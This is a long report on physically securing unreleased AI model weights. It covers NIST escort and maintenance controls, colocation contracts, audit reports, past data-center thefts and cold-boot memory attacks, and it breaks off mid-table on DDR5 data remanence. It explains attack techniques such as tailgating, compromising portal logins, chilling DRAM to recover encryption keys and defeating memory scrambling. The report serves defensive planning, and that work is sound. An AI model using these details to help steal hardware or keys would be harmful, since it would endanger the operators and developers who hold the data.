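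California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers insiders, but the law sets no minimum standards for locks, escorts or erasure. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a missing drive would not normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law as amended.

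### Disagreement over the top levels, and the cost

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed on fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. On either view, the extra guards and searches would add little protection. The case for SL5 depends on a position between the two, that enough independent barriers can make even a state's best attempt fail. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, without evidence that those are the right numbers.

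Experts argued most heatedly about measures that slow people down. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have authorized access, while others considered so small a number unnecessary or impossible. RAND's partial answer is to give staff restricted software interfaces that let them use weights without copying them. That helps with researchers, but a technician who opens the server bypasses the interface. If technicians counted toward the limit, a large site that needs 14 repairs a day would also struggle to stay within it.

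Stricter vetting also takes time. Thiergart argued that U.S. government clearances take too long for the AI industry and that extreme compartmentalization would make research prohibitively slow. She also doubted that engineers would move to remote data centers, and noted that many of the industry's technical staff are not U.S. citizens. The draft standard describes a private alternative with five tiers, in which people in the top tier are interviewed and screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has limits and that developers may need government help against a hostile state. They also say that how to monitor staff under state privacy laws is an open problem. If service contracts required such vetting, an operator could no longer accept whichever engineer the manufacturer had available that day.

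At SL5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the service running. In its example, when a production system has a critical fault, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose it, even if the service stays down.

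## Admitting and escorting technicians

Suppose a network card fails in an AI server and the manufacturer sends a field engineer to replace it. In a DGX B300, the network cards share a tray with the accelerators, so replacing a fairly cheap part means sliding out the most valuable ones. The operator has to let the engineer replace the card and do nothing else.

Most of the published rules for a technician's visit come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Codes for its maintenance controls start with MA, and codes for its physical access controls start with PE. A number in parentheses, as in MA-5(1), marks an enhancement, which is an extra requirement for systems that need more protection. NIST leaves many details to each organization, such as how often to review the visitor log, so two sites can both comply and still treat the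 same technician very differently.

### Before the engineer arrives

The visit starts with a work order. NIST's MA-2 control requires the operator to approve and keep records of all maintenance, on site or remote. A useful work order lists the server, the faulty part and its slot, the replacement's serial number and the expected duration of the job. An escort needs these details to check the work, though NIST doesn't prescribe them.

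Staff then check the engineer against the list of authorized maintenance companies or people that MA-5 requires. A list of people is much safer, because staff using a list of companies could admit anyone with a convincing company badge. The manufacturer can send the engineer's name and photograph when it books the visit, and staff can confirm both by calling a number they already have on file.

Whether an engineer needs an escort depends on screening. Under MA-5, only people who hold the required access authorization may work alone. For everyone else, the operator must name a technically competent supervisor who has that authorization. An engineer who visits many customers will rarely have passed each one's screening, so an escort is usually needed. Cloud providers that serve the U.S. government may also have nationality rules. In *Maintenance Personnel*, FedRAMP, the program that approves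 cloud services for federal use, asks providers to document them.

Before anyone opens the server, the operator moves its jobs to other machines and shuts it down. MA-5(1), the enhancement for maintenance workers without clearance, also requires the operator to sanitize all volatile memory, then remove or disconnect all nonvolatile storage and secure it. On a DGX B300, this means removing or disconnecting ten drives to replace one network card. The operator has to devise other controls for storage that can't be removed, such as the flash that the BMC runs on. One option is to change the BMC's passwords before and after the visit.

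Many cloud providers don't have to remove a server's drives before a technician works on it. FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its standard sets of controls, requires only the escort half of MA-5(1), so a provider can comply with all the drives still in the server. Protecting the data then depends on the escort and any encryption the operator has set up. For a server that holds unreleased weights, removing the drives is worth the extra time because it protects them even if the escort looks away.

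### At the door

NIST's PE-3 control, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's catalog, requires staff to verify each person's authorization before letting them in and to log entries and exits. PE-8 requires the site to keep a visitor record, which NIST suggests should include the visitor's name, employer, signature and form of identification, the times of entry and departure, the purpose of the visit and the person visited.

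Someone who tailgates, or walks in behind an authorized person, appears in neither record. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) describes a typical case in which the intruder poses as a delivery worker and asks an employee to hold the door. Data centers receive deliveries of heavy equipment, so the request may not seem odd. An access control vestibule, which PE-3(8) covers, prevents tailgating with two interlocking doors and a space between them where staff or sensors can check that only one person has entered.

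The operator then inspects the technician's tools. NIST's control MA-3 requires operators to approve and monitor maintenance tools, and its enhancements add checking tools for unauthorized modifications and scanning diagnostic media before use. NIST warns that people can unknowingly bring malicious code into a building on their tools.

Diagnostic laptops are the hardest tools to control. An engineer's laptop may have been connected to other customers' machines that week, and it may leave with logs from the operator's. MA-3(3) gives four ways to handle equipment that could hold the operator's information: confirm that it holds none, sanitize or destroy it, keep it on site, or have a designated official approve its removal. The simplest arrangement is for the operator to own the laptop, install the manufacturer's diagnostic software on it and keep it on site permanently. The engineer then brings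 only hand tools. Manufacturers may resist this, so the operator should settle it in the support contract before an engineer arrives.

If the laptop connects to the manufacturer's support center during the repair, the visit also counts as remote maintenance. MA-4 then requires strong authentication, records of the session and disconnection at the end. An escort at the rack can't see what a remote specialist is doing, so someone also has to review the session log.

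### At the rack and on the way out

PE-3(1) calls for permission to reach the system itself, in addition to permission to enter the building. If each cabinet has an electronic lock, the operator can unlock only the cabinet on the work order, and only during the visit.

The escort doesn't need to be able to do the repair, but does need to recognize wrong work. That takes some specific knowledge:

- which part the engineer has come to replace, and what it looks like
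- which other parts come out with it, and what they hold
- which ports the job requires
- how long the job normally takes
- how to stop the work, and whom to call

A security guard can make sure the engineer stays in the right aisle, but usually can't tell which cable belongs in which port. An escort with the parts inventory would know, for instance, that if the BMC fails on a Dell PowerEdge XE9780, its module should stay on site because it also carries the TPM.

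Even a knowledgeable escort gets tired. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* notes that vigilance is mentally demanding and that people can't sustain it for long. On a long repair, the operator can change escorts partway through or call a break during which nobody touches the machine.

Before a component leaves for outside repair or replacement, MA-2 requires a designated person to approve its removal and the operator to sanitize it. PE-3(2) adds perimeter checks, which may be random, for data or parts leaving the building. Counting parts works better than searching people: when an engineer replaces a failed card, the work order lists the serial numbers of the new card and the failed one, and staff resolve any discrepancy before the engineer leaves.

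The maintenance record then ends with the date and time, the work done, the names of the engineer and the escort, and the parts removed or replaced. MA-2 also requires a check that security controls still work after the repair, and someone other than the visitor does this. Staff who review access logs under PE-6 look for visits outside normal hours, repeated entries to areas a person doesn't normally use, unusually long stays and doors opened out of sequence.

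### The SL5 draft's two-person rule

NIST's PE-2(3) lets each organization choose who may enter without an escort. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only holders of SenL-5, the highest of its five clearance tiers, to enter a Red Zone unescorted, and it requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Everyone else, from vendors to staff one tier below, must be continuously escorted by a SenL-5 holder, and the operator must log all activities.

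The draft doesn't specify how many escorts a vendor needs. A vendor with one escort would be in the room with only one authorized person, so the cautious reading is that each visit requires two escorts unless another SenL-5 holder is already there.

These escorts could be hard to find. The draft describes SenL-5 as the tier for custodians of the weights, who are unlikely to be hardware technicians, but MA-5 requires a supervisor who understands the maintenance. The operator must either teach custodians to recognize a bad repair or give hardware technicians the top clearance. Clearing technicians would increase the number of people trusted with the weights, which some of RAND's experts wanted to limit to a few dozen at most.

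The draft also requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights and the keys that protect them. One method is to split a secret so that neither person holds all of it. After a repair, this could stop a technician from unlocking a server's drives alone when the server returns to service.

### Video, rack locks and a second person

Each of these measures can reduce the need for an escort in some situations.

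| Measure | What it adds | Can it replace an escort? |
|---|---|---|
| Video | A record for later review, or a remote observer if someone watches live | Not for work inside a server, where hands and metal hide the details |
| Per-rack locks | Keep a visitor out of every cabinet except the one on the work order | Sometimes, for people who have no reason to open a rack |
| Two-person rule | A second authorized person who would have to miss the theft or join in | Yes, for the operator's own screened technicians |

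NIST's control enhancement for video surveillance requires an organization to record footage, review it and keep it for periods the organization chooses, but doesn't require live monitoring. An operator that relies on cameras to stop a theft in progress therefore also needs someone to watch them live.

Locks also give guards more time to respond. Under the U.S. government rules that the SL5 draft adapts, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, but within 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. Cleaners and pump contractors may still need an escort when the hardware is locked, because MA-5(5) requires anyone who works unescorted near the system to have access authorization, even if their job doesn't involve the computers.

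The two-person rule works only if the two people are independent. Two engineers from the same contractor share an employer and perhaps a recruiter. NIST suggests rotating the people who share authorization duties to make collusion harder, and an operator can rotate escorts for the same reason.

### The Sumitomo Mitsui case

RAND lists the 2004 attempt on Sumitomo Mitsui's London offices as a case of attackers posing as overnight janitors. The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), based on interviews with Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, gives an account more troubling for anyone designing an escort system: a security supervisor at the bank repeatedly smuggled in two hackers. When other workers challenged him, he said the men were there for a card game.

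The hackers installed commercial software that recorded keystrokes. The Register says early reports of specialist hardware were wrong. iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist* adds that the program stored its recordings on the bank's own computers, so the network defenses had no outgoing traffic to detect. The supervisor let the men back in three or four weeks later. They collected the passwords and tried to transfer £229 million, but made an error in the transfer instructions, and the bank lost nothing.

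The supervisor had turned down the sensitivity of the motion-activated cameras so they wouldn't record the visits, but he missed two or three cameras, which showed him entering with two strangers. Staff raised the alarm because the men had cut cables and damaged computers on their way out.

An escort rule would have done little here, because the insider was someone the bank trusted to control access. A second guard from a different team could have made the plan harder to carry out, as could a rule barring whoever staffs the door from changing the camera settings. The bank later linked its physical and electronic access systems and began requiring one-time passwords and fingerprints to log on.

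### Badges and emergencies

Routine exceptions often weaken the procedure. A contractor who comes every week may get a permanent badge to save time. Under PE-3, people with permanent access authorization don't count as visitors, so the contractor no longer needs a visitor's escort or appears in the visitor record. The badge may also keep working after the contractor changes jobs, because the operator may not hear about the change. Badges that expire with each work order avoid this problem, and a contract can require the vendor to report departures promptly.

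Emergencies create pressure to skip steps. NIST anticipates that manufacturers' staff may need access with little or no notice and suggests temporary credentials, valid once or for a very short time. An operator with spare accelerators can leave most broken servers until morning, but not a coolant leak or an electrical fault. NIST advises weighing the risks of requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. The operator should decide in advance who may open the door in these cases. Afterward, staff can review the video, count the parts and inspect the machines for every rack the emergency crew could reach, as they would after an unescorted visit.

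### What covert tests have found

The best published tests of entry checks come from government buildings. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent investigators into 14 federal facilities carrying a bag that held a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. In GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), contract guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests. The agency that oversees the guards ran its own tests from 2020 through 2023, and GAO found that guards missed the item in about half of the 488 usable cases.

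Later tests at Veterans Affairs medical centers went worse. Staff at all 30 locations failed to detect a multi-tool with a prohibited blade, and investigators got into nonpublic areas at 8 of 16, according to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026). Only two buildings had metal detectors. One was not in use, and officers did not respond when the other went off.

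These results don't give a failure rate for data centers because GAO did not choose its 2025 sites to be representative. All of them served the public, whereas a data center has few visitors and can check each one carefully. But a drive can be smaller than a baton, and technicians carry metal tools, so data-center guards learn very little when a detector goes off. This is another reason to match serial numbers at the exit.

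Testing alone doesn't improve the guards. The recorded reason for more than 80 percent of the 488 failures was "human factor". GAO found that the written accounts sometimes pointed to a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a botched second search. An operator that tests its escorts should record exactly what they missed, so it can fix the cause.

### Escort hours at a large site

The planning figure for a site of 100,000 accelerators is about 100 hands-on repairs a week. The time that escorts need is:

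escort hours per week = repairs per week × hours per visit × escorts per visit

We assume each visit takes two hours, including entry and exit checks, and each escort spends 30 hours a week escorting, with the rest going to training, leave and paperwork. The low and high rows use the lowest and highest repair estimates, 54 and 430 a week.

| Repairs per week | Hours with one escort | Staff needed | Hours with two escorts | Staff needed |
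|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 108 | 4 | 216 | 8 |
| 100 | 200 | 7 | 400 | 14 |
| 430 | 860 | 29 | 1,720 | 58 |

Drive replacements, with one escort each, would add about 48 hours a week to this for every 1 percent of the site's server drives that fail in a year.

Finding 14 escorts who understand the hardware and can pass the screening is probably harder than paying them, especially if all of them need the SL5 draft's top clearance. If each escort cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $2.8 million a year. That is about a thousandth of the $3 billion that the site's accelerators alone would have cost at $30,000 each.

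A small site with 1,000 accelerators needs about one repair a week, or two hours of escorting. Keeping one escort on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take six people working 30 hours each, so scheduled daytime visits make far more sense for small sites.

### Ways to need fewer escorts

Grouping repairs saves time because the entry and exit checks happen once per visit. If the checks take an hour and each repair takes an hour, 100 single-repair visits need 200 escort hours. At five repairs per visit, the same work takes 20 six-hour visits, or 120 escort hours. But a six-hour visit is much harder to watch closely than a two-hour one.

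An operator can also have its own screened technicians do most of the work and call the manufacturer only for difficult faults. If its technicians handled 90 of the 100 weekly repairs, outside engineers would need only 20 escort hours. Requiring the technicians to work in pairs would add 180 hours for the second person, which brings the total back to 200. But the second technician can help with the repair, and fewer outsiders enter the server room.

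An operator can also move the server instead of admitting the visitor. NIST's MA-7 lets an organization restrict or prohibit repairs in place and send equipment to trusted maintenance facilities. An operator could do something similar on its own site by having staff remove the drives from faulty servers and bring the servers to a repair room. One escort might then watch several benches, and the engineer would never see the racks. This works better for failed parts inside a single server than for faults in the cables or cooling of a whole rack.

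Robots could take over the simplest replacements, such as drives that slide out of the front of a server. Accelerators are harder, because the robot would have to handle heavy trays and, on some racks, cooling hoses. Someone still has to load the spares, empty the bin of failed drives and repair the robot. Whoever controls its software can also pull any drive it can reach. An operator considering a robot should ask how often a person has to step in, because each time could mean another escorted visit.

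## Servicing in rented data-center space

A company can enforce escort rules only where it controls physical access, and many AI developers don't control access to the data centers they use. They rent accelerators from a cloud company, which may in turn rent the building.

### The companies between a developer and its servers

CoreWeave, a cloud company, rents out accelerators in 43 data centers. Nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Other companies own at least some of the buildings. Applied Digital (2025), which designs, builds and operates data centers, announced two leases of about 15 years to host 250 megawatts of CoreWeave's equipment in Ellendale, North Dakota.

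A developer whose model runs in data-center space that CoreWeave rents has a contract with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave has one with the landlord. In Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025) for Building 4, the landlord is a separate subsidiary. A landlord may hire another firm for guards or remote hands. Salute, which entered the industry through physical security, now provides services to 80 percent of data-center operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

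TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* describes another layer of leasing at a campus in Abernathy, Texas. Aligned Data Centers owns the land and leases it to a landlord company, which sublets to Fluidstack, a company that supplies computing to AI developers and is a partner in the joint venture developing the campus. Google also has a role in some of Fluidstack's leases. Under a contract in Law Insider's database, Google may fix a default by Fluidstack before the landlord can end the lease, but a separate "Access Agreement" binds neither Google nor the landlord. Promises about access protect a developer only if the company that controls entry has agreed to them.

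Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's adviser on physical security, compares customers' control over who reaches their equipment in *Data centre security* (2023). It rates that control as high for an organization that owns its data center, medium for a colocation tenant and none for a cloud customer. It rates colocation tenants' control over staffing as low. These are broad judgments, and a very large customer can negotiate for more control.

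### From a ticket to the cage

Remote-hands work starts with a ticket in the site's customer portal. STACK Infrastructure, which leases data-center space, gives each tenant several kinds of account. Its *STACK Lease Policies and Procedures* (2026) lets a tenant's technical administrator order remote hands, approve temporary visitors and sign for deliveries, but not add or remove permanent badges. A billing administrator can only view invoices. The technical administrator doesn't need physical access, so someone who has never visited the site can send a technician to the servers.

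Site staff then have to decide whether the request is genuine. A login shows that someone has the right password, which may be enough for restarting a server. Before opening a server or moving a part, staff can call a second person at the tenant, using a phone number from the contract, and ask for the tenant's own work-order number.

The site's technician usually enters the cage alone, but outside visitors may need an escort. Under STACK Infrastructure's 2025 edition of the same policies, tenants' guests received inactive access cards and a tenant representative had to escort them throughout their visit. A distant tenant under this rule has to send someone, appoint a local representative or rely on remote hands.

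The site closes the ticket with notes and perhaps photographs and serial numbers. The technician chooses what to photograph, so the tenant should compare the ticket with records the technician can't edit, such as the cabinet lock's log, the site's badge log and the server's event log. If the ticket describes ten minutes of work and the log shows the cabinet unlocked for fifty, the tenant should ask for the security video.

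### What a stolen portal login could open

Hackers stole customer-portal logins for two of Asia's largest colocation companies, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) of Singapore. The theft affected about 2,000 customers, and the hackers logged in to at least five customers' accounts, according to a Bloomberg report in The Columbian.

Resecurity, the security firm that investigated the hackers, published more detail in *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* (2023). The hackers looked for customers who could order remote hands. Some of the portals also handled access permissions and the movement of equipment. The hackers took a list of surveillance cameras and broke into an email account that one site used to register visitors. They also collected phone numbers and identity-card references, which Resecurity believes the site used to verify customers. If a site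 keeps its call-back numbers in the same portal, a thief may also have them or be able to change them.

| Portal function | What a false request could lead to | Check outside the portal |
|---|---|---|
| Remote hands | A technician disconnects or removes a part in good faith | A call to a second person at the tenant |
| Visitor approval | A stranger enters as the tenant's guest | The tenant confirms the visitor's name and photograph, and sends an escort |
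| Equipment movement | A server leaves the site, or an unknown device arrives | Staff match serial numbers and release equipment only to carriers the contract names |

9to5Mac wrote that the stolen privileges could have allowed physical access to servers. That follows from what the portals could do, but nobody has shown that the hackers used a login to send anyone to a rack. GDS confirmed that hackers breached a support website in 2021, while STT GDC found no evidence of a breach of its portal that year. Both companies denied any risk to customers' systems or data. Resecurity, which sells security services, says it infiltrated the group, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

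Resecurity sent its first warnings in September 2021, but the companies did not begin forcing customers to change passwords until around January 2023. Some customers told Resecurity that nobody had notified them.

Equinix's *Protecting Data Centers Against Emerging Cybersecurity Threats* (2024) recommends multifactor login for customer portals, which would make a stolen password much less useful. A tenant can also split account permissions among several people. At STACK, a tenant's primary administrator can restrict what a custom account may do, so the person who orders work doesn't have to be the one who approves visitors.

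### Shared halls, cages, suites and whole buildings

Who can reach a rented server also depends on the space around it. The entries below describe common arrangements, which a contract can change.

| Space | Who holds the keys | Who controls cameras and logs | Who else passes the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet in a shared hall | The site, and often the tenant | The site, though the tenant can add a recording lock or a camera inside the cabinet | Other tenants, their contractors and site staff |
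| Locked cage in a shared hall | The tenant and usually the site | The site in the hall, and the tenant inside the cage if it installs its own | Other tenants, outside the mesh |
| Private suite | The tenant, with emergency access for the site | The tenant inside, the site in the corridors | Site staff and building contractors |
| Single-tenant building | The tenant, and the landlord as the lease allows | Whoever the lease makes responsible | The landlord's maintenance crews |

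A cage keeps other tenants away from the servers, but it doesn't keep out the site's own technicians ("remote hands") if the site has a key. The site needs a way in during a fire or a leak, so one compromise is to keep the emergency key in a sealed box that records each opening and alerts the tenant.

*The data hall*, published by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, advises tenants who rent a whole suite to treat its boundary as a second perimeter. They can run their own electronic access system, separate from the site's, and have their own security team compare the entry log with approved work.

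Even when a tenant rents a whole building, the landlord may still have access to it. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises data-center tenants to restrict access by landlords and their agents, including in the lease's maintenance and construction terms. Other tenants may also be close by. At the Lake Mariner campus in New York, TeraWulf leases 380 megawatts to Fluidstack and 60 to Core42.

### The UK's advice to tenants

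Under the UK guidance from NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre, the owner of the data remains responsible for the risk, whichever kind of data center it chooses. Operators often have few of their own staff on site, according to NPSA's *People risks for users* (2023), so tenants should ask how the operator screens and monitors staff. In its advice to site owners, NPSA also warns that tight deadlines for hiring contractors create pressure to skip screening.

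*The data hall* has the most practical suggestions for servicing:

- Put tamper-evident seals on racks and cables, and inspect them regularly.
- Keep the company's name off racks, rooms and uniforms.
- Ask whether cooling and power equipment sits outside the hall, so its technicians rarely need to enter.
- Get advance notice of planned work, and enough detail about unplanned outages to spot suspicious patterns.
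- Keep a register of the devices people may bring in.

An unexplained outage could hide the disconnection of a server, so outage records are as useful as the visitor log. When the NPSA (2023) guidance came out, DatacenterDynamics predicted that experienced operators would find it too general to be very useful. For example, it doesn't set a minimum time for keeping video. But it works well as a list of questions for a tenant choosing its first site. NPSA also recommends that sites give customers security details under a confidentiality agreement during bidding, when a tenant has the most leverage.

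### What audit reports leave out

Most tenants can't inspect every site, so they rely on outside auditors. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, judged against criteria from the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. The security criteria cover physical access to data centers and the removal of data before equipment is discarded.

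Auditors test samples, so a clean report can't show that the right person serviced a particular server. Two parts of the report deserve close reading: the duties that the tenant must perform, such as telling the site when an authorized employee leaves, and the subcontractors that the audit excluded. If a cloud company's report excludes the building's owner, a developer needs the owner's report as well.

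ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing security risks. Its 2022 edition lists 14 physical controls, including entry, monitoring, equipment maintenance and disposal. A company chooses the controls that apply to it and records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. The certificate doesn't include those choices or any test results, so a tenant should ask for the statement and check that the certificate covers the building where it rents space.

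PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, has more specific physical rules. Sites must escort visitors in areas that handle card data, and keep visitor logs and camera or entry records for at least three months. But a hall of AI servers may hold no card data, which would put it outside the assessment. None of the three standards specifically requires a site to call a second person before a technician pulls a drive.

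A certificate can also be fake. SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026) describes a chief executive who created his own auditing entity and used it to certify his data center at the highest rating. He won a $10.7 million contract from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. In January 2026 prosecutors filed an agreement that defers his prosecution and requires $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty. A tenant can avoid this by checking that the auditor is recognized and confirming the report with it directly.

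### Contract terms for a rented site

A tenant that wants stronger protection than the standards require has to put it in the contract. The main terms are:

- **Named staff.** The site lists everyone who may enter the tenant's space, including contractors' employees, and reports changes promptly.
- **Notice of entry.** The site announces planned work in advance and reports emergency entry within a fixed time.
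- **Logs and footage.** The site hands over entry records and video by a deadline, and keeps them for longer than the gap between the tenant's inventories. If a tenant counts its drives every six months, three months of video may not show who took a missing one.
- **No removal of parts.** Nothing leaves the space without a written release that lists its serial number. Failed drives stay until the tenant decides what to do with them.
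- **Audit rights.** NPSA's *Supply Chain Security Considerations* suggests a right to audit regularly, and also after any security incident, breach or significant change in operations.

The contract also needs to define an incident. One CoreWeave customer agreement counts a breach of physical safeguards, as well as unauthorized access to data, as a security incident. This is useful because a broken seal may be the only evidence a tenant gets. CMS's *Key issues to consider when outsourcing to a data centre provider* advises settling in advance who pays for a data breach. A developer that rents from a cloud company should require that company to get the same terms from the building's owner, since the developer can't enforce a lease it hasn't signed.

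### The Chicago robberies

C I Host, a Dallas company, ran a colocation site on the third floor of a Chicago building. Thieves hit it four times between August 2005 and October 2007, according to Miner (2007) in *Insecure Servers*. Police reports cited by Goodin (2007) in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* describe two of the cases. In September 2005 someone cut through a wall into the hallway, and a year later an intruder held a gun to an employee's head. On October 2, 2007, at least two masked intruders cut through a wall with a power saw, attacked the night manager with a stun gun and took at least 20 servers. Thibodeau (2008), in *Data center robbery leads to new thinking on security*, reported that the intruders held the manager for two hours.

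Miner found that police, customers and the company all seemed to suspect inside help, though he named no suspect. The thieves cut through the wall at a spot where cutting a foot to either side would have left them blocked. They took only the expensive servers from one customer's locked cabinet, though only the manager had the key. *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007) reports that C I Host's lawyer said the thieves probably knew the building and the company's operations.

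The site advertised biometric locks and round-the-clock cameras. When Miner visited with a customer, the guard checked the customer's identification, ignored Miner and left both of them in the server room, where most servers sat on open racks. Police said no guards were there on the night of the last robbery. Customers said that support staff blamed a router fault for several days, and that their contracts excluded liability even for negligence. One customer estimated that a dozen or more customers lost about $750,000 in total. The case is nearly twenty years old and involves a low-cost site, but notice of entry, access to camera footage and audit rights would each have helped its tenants.

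### Insider incidents since 2020

There appears to be no publicly documented case since 2020 of a colocation site's staff stealing a tenant's drives or servers. The closest case involves a driver working on jobs for Wisetek, a disposal company, who pleaded guilty to stealing equipment in 2023, including sensitive government devices (Staub, 2025, *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*). The US Department of Justice has also charged two men over the destruction of government databases at a federal contractor, but the charges concern computer access, not hardware.

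Uptime Institute (2023), which advises data-center operators, sees the industry's lack of incidents as a sign that security works, but warns that physical breaches are more likely than ever. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of this, because a site has little reason to publicize a missing drive. Thieves may also find it easier to steal from trucks than from server rooms. Fortune (2026) reported the theft of about $1 million of data-center equipment in Jacksonville, Florida.

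### The case for specialist operators

Renting may still be safer for many tenants, because guarding a site has a large fixed cost. A round-the-clock guard post needs about six people whether it protects one cage or a whole building. If each guard cost $80,000 a year, the post would cost $480,000, or $4,800 per tenant in a building with 100 tenants. According to Miner, Equinix's Chicago site had biometric checks, pass codes and a series of locked doors, and its guards checked any car parked alongside for more than five minutes. One C I Host customer, who paid $3,800 a year, thought Equinix would cost two to four times as much.

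Renting also separates duties, because the guards and the tenant's system administrators work for different companies. An administrator who wanted to steal a drive would have to get past guards they don't control, and couldn't delete the site's entry records. At Sumitomo Mitsui, by contrast, a single security supervisor could both admit the intruders and adjust the cameras.

These advantages are greatest at the building's entrance, since guards usually can't judge the work done at the rack. The cost argument is also weaker for a company the size of CoreWeave, which could afford its own guards. A developer that leases a whole building can leave the fence and lobby to the landlord's guards and have its own screened staff control the server hall.

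## Memory contents after power is cut

When a technician replaces a faulty memory module, the old one usually goes into a returns box and leaves the building. DRAM loses its data gradually after power is cut, so for a short time the module may still hold whatever the server was working on, including the key that opens the server's encrypted drives. How long the data survives depends on the module and its temperature.

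### Why the charge lingers

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory must recharge, or refresh, every cell many times a second. The usual refresh period is 64 or 32 milliseconds, but most cells keep their data for much longer, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). Engineers set the period for the worst conditions the memory must handle because one wrong bit can crash a program, though someone trying to recover a secret can tolerate many wrong bits. Cold slows the leak, so a chilled chip keeps its data longer.

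Without power, each memory cell settles at a resting value of 0 or 1, depending on the wiring. To measure this decay, researchers fill the memory with a random pattern, cut the power for a set time and count the bits that have changed. Fully decayed memory has an error rate of about 50 percent because about half of the cells match the original pattern by chance.

### The first cold-boot attacks

In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested one desktop and five laptops made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the time for memory to lose all its data after power was cut ranged from about 2.5 seconds on one machine to an average of 35 seconds on another. Newer memory tended to lose data faster. They then used a cheap consumer product to cool the memory of four machines to about −50 °C before cutting the power.

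| Machine | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 desktop | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| 2001 laptop | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| 2003 laptop | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| 2006 laptop | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

In a more extreme test, a module from the 1999 desktop was taken out of the computer and kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour, and only 0.17 percent of its bits changed. Engineers had known since the 1970s that cold preserves DRAM. Halderman and colleagues showed that this was a security risk by recovering the keys of several popular disk-encryption programs, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. People now call the technique a cold-boot attack, after the term for starting a computer that has been off.

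Halderman and colleagues looked for encryption keys because one small key unlocks a whole disk, and the software has to keep it in memory while the disk is in use. Keys are also unusually easy to recover from damaged data. To save time, encryption software expands a 256-bit key from 32 bytes to 240 and keeps the longer version in memory. The extra bytes are all computed from the original key, so they help to correct errors. With 10 percent of the bits decayed, the team could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key within seconds.

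### Scrambled and soldered memory

Later processors made these attacks harder. Many that use DDR3 or DDR4 memory scramble data by combining it with a pseudorandom pattern before writing it. Engineers introduced scrambling to reduce electrical noise, and it gives only weak protection.

Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016), in *Lest We Forget*, defeated the memory scrambling on Intel computers with DDR3, needing at most 128 bytes of known contents to recover the rest. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, compared DDR3 notebooks with newer Intel desktop processors that use DDR4. The newer scrambler used 4,096 patterns per memory channel, up from 16, but the team still recovered a disk-encryption key. Kumar, Nanote and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LFSR-based Scrambling to Mitigate Stencil Attack on Main Memory*, trace the weakness of DDR3 scrambling to a rule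 that is the same on every device, which makes the patterns predictable.

One Intel datasheet described the scrambler as a way to "encrypt/protect the contents of memory", so an operator checking specifications could mistake scrambling for encryption. To avoid this, the operator can ask the manufacturer whether the processor encrypts memory with a standard cipher, such as AES, under a key that changes at every restart.

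Yitbarek and colleagues also measured how long seven DDR3 and DDR4 modules held their data. At normal temperatures, the modules lost much of it within 3 seconds. At −25 °C, they kept 90 to 99 percent of it for the roughly 5 seconds it took to move them to another machine. One of the DDR3 modules lost data faster than the newer DDR4 ones, so an operator can't infer a safe waiting time from a module's generation.

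Some compact computers have their memory chips soldered to the main board. This slows an attacker down, but Yitbarek and colleagues don't consider it a full defense, because a determined attacker can remove the chips or restart the machine with other software. Soldering stops a technician from casually pocketing a module, but when a memory chip fails, the whole board leaves with it, and so does everything else on the board.

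### Results on DDR5

The firmware company 3mdeb published two rounds of results on recent memory. In 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024), a DDR5 laptop lost its data in under a second. Even when the testers restored the power as fast as they could, at least 36 percent of the bits had changed. A DDR4 desktop lost its data far more slowly, at about 19 to 20 °C:

| Time without power | Wrong bits | Bytes still intact |
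|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.08% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 6.3% | 59% |
| 30 seconds | 23.4% | 12% |
| 1 minute | 46.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 minutes | 49.5% | 0.4% |

The last column is a calculation that treats errors as independent:

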